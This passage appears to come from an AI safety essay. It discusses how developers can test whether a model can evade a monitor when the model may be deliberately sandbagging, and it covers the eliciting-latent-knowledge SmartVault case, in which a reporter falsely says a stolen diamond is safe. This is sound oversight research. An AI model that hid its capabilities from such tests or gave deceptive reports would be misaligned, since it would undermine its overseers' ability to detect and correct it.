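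A developer can estimate this success rate by running the same training on abilities of similar difficulty that the model is known to have. If training often fails to bring those out, its failure with the monitor is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Demonstrations make the test stronger because the model doesn't have to find the strategy by chance, and a model that is deliberately avoiding the strategy doesn't choose which examples it trains on. Demonstrations can also teach something new, so success after thousands of them doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. Whether it did matters less to a developer deciding what to guard against, since a model that can learn a strategy from a few examples may encounter such examples elsewhere.

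The inference is equally risky when a model fails to report something. If the diamond has been stolen and the SmartVault's reporter answers that it is safe, the system may have no information about the theft, or the reporter may be a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues separate these possibilities by looking at what else the system gets right. If it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because thieves have put a fake on the pedestal, its calculations must contain information about the theft, whatever the reporter answers.
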